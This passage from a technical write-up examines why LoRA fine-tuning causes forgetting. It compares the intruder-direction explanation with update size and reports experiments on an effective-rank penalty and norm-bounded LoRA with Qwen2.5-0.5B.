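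The alignment explanation is plausible because ordinary text often activates the leading input directions most, so a change there affects many predictions. A randomly placed intruder needs a large singular value to have the same effect. Measuring perplexity for the artificial updates would test this directly, since they have equal size and only some create intruders. Counting intruders in OPLoRA models would be another test. If those models forget much less than LoRA models with equally many intruders, damage to the old directions must matter more than the new directions do.

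Tests of PiSSA, which trains the leading directions themselves, can't distinguish between the two explanations. PiSSA also produced many intruders in the experiments of Shuttleworth and colleagues, so both explanations predict some extra forgetting. In the mixed-task runs of Sawada and Goyal, it had a higher Wikipedia perplexity than LoRA (21.6 against 19.6) but a lower perplexity on code (5.16 against 5.82), and it fitted the training data better.

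### Spreading the update over more directions

If a few strong directions cause forgetting, spreading the same change over many directions should help. Sawada and Goyal found that LoRA uses its directions unevenly. At rank 896, the effective rank of the update was only 361. They added a penalty that rewards even use:

$$\text{training loss} - \lambda \ln \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

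The fraction measures how many directions carry the update's squared size. Singular values of 3 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.22, and two equal values give 2. One can compute it from $A$ and $B$ without a singular value decomposition.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the mixture of mathematics, Hausa and translation. Methods that barely changed the model had a Wikipedia perplexity of 13.0 to 13.2. "Unaligned" is the share of the total singular value that falls on directions whose best match is below 0.9.

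| Training, r = 896 | Effective rank | Training perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 | 96.0% |
| With penalty, λ = 0.01 | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 | 97.2% |
| With penalty, λ = 0.1 | 888 | 4.53 | 14.6 | 97.3% |
| Norm-bounded LoRA | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 | – |

The penalty removed most of the forgetting and improved the fit to the new data, so the reduction in forgetting didn't come from learning less. The unaligned share hardly changed, which is good evidence that it doesn't drive forgetting, but we can conclude little from this result about leading intruders.

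The measure would probably miss a change in the leading vectors. One whose best match rises from 0.3 to 0.7 stops being an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5 but still counts as unaligned at 0.9. Even a complete realignment of the top ten could go unnoticed, because they contribute so little to the total. The threshold theory predicts fewer leading intruders when an update of fixed size is more spread out. The obvious test is to count the intruders among the top ten, but nobody has reported that count for these adapters.

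The update's size could again explain the result. Norm-bounded LoRA, an existing method that limits the update's largest singular value, did nearly as well without the penalty. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of spreading the update across more directions from the effect of controlling its norm. Limiting the largest singular value can itself force an update to spread, since one with a total size (Frobenius norm) of 10 and no singular value above 1 must use at least 100 directions. The penalty doesn't directly reward a smaller update, because doubling every singular value leaves the penalty unchanged. But training with it could still have produced a smaller update, so a fair test would compare adapters with the same total size and different effective ranks.

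The benefit also depended heavily on rank. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty lowered Wikipedia perplexity by 1.04 at rank 512 and 0.34 at rank 128, and made almost no difference at rank 4. A small adapter has few directions over which to spread its update, and in these runs LoRA at rank 4 forgot little anyway, with a Wikipedia perplexity of 13.6. The largest gains came at ranks far above those that people normally use.

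An evenly spread update can still cause a lot of forgetting. When Sawada and Goyal trained PiSSA on grade-school mathematics alone, its update had an effective rank of 829 out of a possible 896 even without the penalty, yet the model's Wikipedia perplexity was 23.2. After training on Hausa instructions, dense fine-tuning had a more evenly spread update than LoRA on the same matrices and forgot more, with an effective rank of 806 against 341 and a Wikipedia perplexity of 23.4 against 21.1.
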